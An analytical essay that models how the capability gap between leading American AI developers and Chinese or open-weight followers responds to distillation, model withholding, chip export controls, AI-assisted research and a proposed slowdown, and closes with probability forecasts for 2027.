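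A follower that loses access to one teacher can turn to others. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers in many cases. That would help most followers, but it would help the strongest ones less. If Moonshot already has the strongest open-weight model, another open-weight teacher can pass on specialised skills but little of the frontier's latest progress.

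Leaders can also reduce what followers learn by keeping their best models private. Suppose the leader begins to hold back every model for three months. The best public model is then 6 points below the leader's real level, and the follower can learn only from the public one. The equation becomes

d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *h* − *k*(*G* − 6),

and the gap settles at 14 points instead of 8. The distance to the best public model, however, returns to 8, so public scores would eventually show no change at all.

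Public scores would be even more misleading at first. The leader would release nothing for three months while the follower kept improving, so the follower's distance to the best public model would shrink from 8 points to 2.8. Observers would probably report that the follower had nearly caught up, even though the real gap had grown slightly to 8.8. Withholding is also a poor test of *k*, because the three followers in the table would gain between 4.5 and 5.8 points in those months, too small a difference to measure.

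A sudden large release has the opposite effect because it gives followers more to learn from. If a leader released a model 6 points better than expected, the three followers would gain an extra 0.4, 1.6 and 2.7 points over the next three months. Followers need time to use the new model, though. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in training, and hardly any of Sol's, so its later models would be better evidence of what it learned from either.

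### Chips and the follower's own work

Export controls act mainly on *h*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Money is also short, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

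Smuggling makes up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so it is uncertain how much a crackdown would reduce *h*.

In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power had not changed much, and that the capability gap had therefore stayed about the same. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, and that American data centre construction could widen it. It was much less certain about the years after that, because China might learn to make better chips. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap may already be widening.

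However, computing power doesn't determine *h* on its own. Amazon is one of five companies that together own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December, according to Raschka. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier. Owning the chips was clearly not enough, though Amazon may have used only a small part of them for Ergo.

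### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI models do much of the work of improving AI, the leader's better models will help it improve faster, and the advantage will grow with the gap. Suppose this adds *s* points a month to the leader's progress for every point of its lead. The equation becomes

d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *h* − (*k* − *s*)*G*.

With an *s* of 0.05, the gap in the worked example settles at 16 points instead of 8. If *s* equals *k*, the gap never settles, and if *s* is larger than *k*, the gap grows at an increasing rate. The steady lag of the past few years would then not help predict the future gap.

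Some evidence suggests that *s* is rising, but there is little evidence about its size. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, the Epoch AI researcher JS Denain discusses OpenAI figures showing that its researchers' spending on the programming tool Codex was doubling every month. He sees this as a sign that they get a lot of value from the tool, but not as strong evidence of runaway progress within six months. Epoch AI expects the effect to become important within a few years, and notes that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models. Followers can also use AI for research, including the leaders' public models, so *h* would rise too.

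### A deliberate slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing the frontier". Parrack defines this as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power it uses, while still deploying AI. The obvious worry in the United States is that Chinese developers would catch up.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post from 1 December, argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from domestic chips, talent and data. American-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models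 in research.

The division is useful, but it differs from the one between *h* and *k*. A smuggled chip helps a follower that has drawn level as much as one far behind, so smuggling belongs to *h*, and a slower leader would not reduce it. Distillation, however, helps less as the gap closes. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to fix.

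In the table of three followers, if the leader slows from 2 points a month to 1.2, the follower that relies mostly on its own work overtakes it in just under a year. The follower that relies mostly on learning from the leader is still 4.4 points behind, because its progress slows along with the leader's. *America First* similarly argues that pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

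Slowing down and cutting off learning at the same time would protect the leader more. The mixed follower would then stay exactly 8 points behind. But the follower that relies mostly on its own work would still close nearly all of the gap within a year, so the leader can't count on this protection while *h* is unknown.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to pace because its main advantage is about nine times China's computing power, not a lead of a few months. If a leading American developer's research is 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's, the developer could give up almost half of its speed before the rival's own work matched it. Parrack also argues that pacing might slow progress only a little overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

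Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. This is a serious problem for the estimate of 1.9, which compares one company with another. Four Chinese developers of equal size would together have slightly more computing power than the American developer. China could also steal a leader's model, which would immediately reduce the gap to zero. In the worked example, the gap would then recover to 5.6 points within a year, but only if the leader could prevent another theft and was still developing at full speed.

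### How earlier forecasts did

In mid-2026, a chart of the lag between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index circulated online. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lags, which reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this date very seriously. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, and the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement had come from programming, where the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

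The straight-line forecast looked good for a while, since the lag on the index was down to 1.2 months when Kimi K3 came out in July. But there was no parity on 3 December. Raschka used a related index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The straight-line forecast was therefore wrong by three months, while the flat average would have been wrong by a little under two. These errors are only approximate because the indexes differ.

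Under the gap equation, a straight-line forecast can go wrong. If the gap starts at 20 points and is heading for 8, with a *k* of 0.1, it shrinks by 1.2 points a month at first. A line with that slope reaches zero after 17 months, when the real gap would still be about 10 points and would have almost stopped shrinking. A lag that has been falling may likewise level off above zero.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in April that China would likely match the capabilities of American models that year. This didn't happen on the ECI, where the gap widened in the second half of the year. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, three months before RAND's prediction. RAND's main argument, that the American advantage in computing power would matter more than a comparison of models at one moment, has held up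 better.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario from the same month in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. In the scenario, China steals research secrets and finished models but never closes the gap. Of the six main Chinese releases since then, four had ECI lags within that range, one had a shorter lag and one a longer one. The forecast has done well so far, but it still has two years to run.

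These few cases favour forecasts of a persistent lag over forecasts of parity. But they all come from a period without a long pause by the leaders or an effective loss of access, so they are little evidence of how the gap would respond to either.

### Forecasts for 2027

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, puts the chance that an open-weight model will briefly lead a major overall ranking in 2027 at 35–45%. It gives only a 13% chance that one will lead for at least a quarter of the year, because a new leader typically holds first place for about seven weeks and several well-funded companies would be trying to retake it. According to the newsletter TheWhiteBox, the head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models put their chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

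The probabilities in the table below are the author's judgment and do not come from the equation. The lag is the time since an American model first matched or exceeded the best Chinese model's ECI score. "First place" means sole first place on either the ECI or the main Artificial Analysis index.

| If, during 2027, | then | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Access, chip supply and the leaders' pace stay much the same | The lag is 3–9 months at the end of the year | 70% |
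| | The lag is over 9 months at the end of the year | 20% |
| | A Chinese model holds first place for at least a day | 10% |
| | A Chinese model holds first place for at least 91 days | 2% |
| Chinese developers lose most of their access to new American models by March | The lag is over 9 months at the end of the year | 35% |
| At least two leading companies keep their best models private for six months or more | A Chinese model holds first place for at least a day | 25% |
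| American leaders halve their pace from early in the year and Chinese developers do not | A Chinese model holds first place for at least a day | 25% |
| AI research tools double the leaders' pace on the ECI | The gap is at least 12 points at the end of the year | 55% |

The range of three to nine months is centred near the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models between 2023 and 2025, with some allowance for the shorter lags of 2026. The 10% chance of a brief Chinese lead is well below FutureSearch's figure for open-weight models. FutureSearch made its forecast when the best open-weight model was 9 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. By December the gap was 18 points, although part of that change came from a revision of the index. The forecast for a loss of access rises only to 35% because a cutoff would probably be incomplete and would take months to affect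 new models.

The forecast chance of a Chinese lead should roughly double if two Chinese releases in a row come within two ECI points of the best American model at least a month after that model's release. A single close result just before a wave of American releases should count for much less, as the Kimi K3 release showed.

After a verified loss of access, the most useful evidence would be how fast the next two or three Chinese models improved. If they improved as fast as before, the 35% should go back to 20%. If they improved half as fast, 60% would be more reasonable, and we should also raise our estimates of how much Chinese developers had been learning from American models.

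Large legal exports of advanced chips to China, or a supply of foreign memory for Huawei, would make a short lag more likely. Most of the effect would come after 2027, because developers first have to install the chips and train on them. If a leader released a model that it had been using privately for months, the measured gap would jump even though the followers had not slowed. In that case, forecasters should date the leader's progress from when it began using the model.
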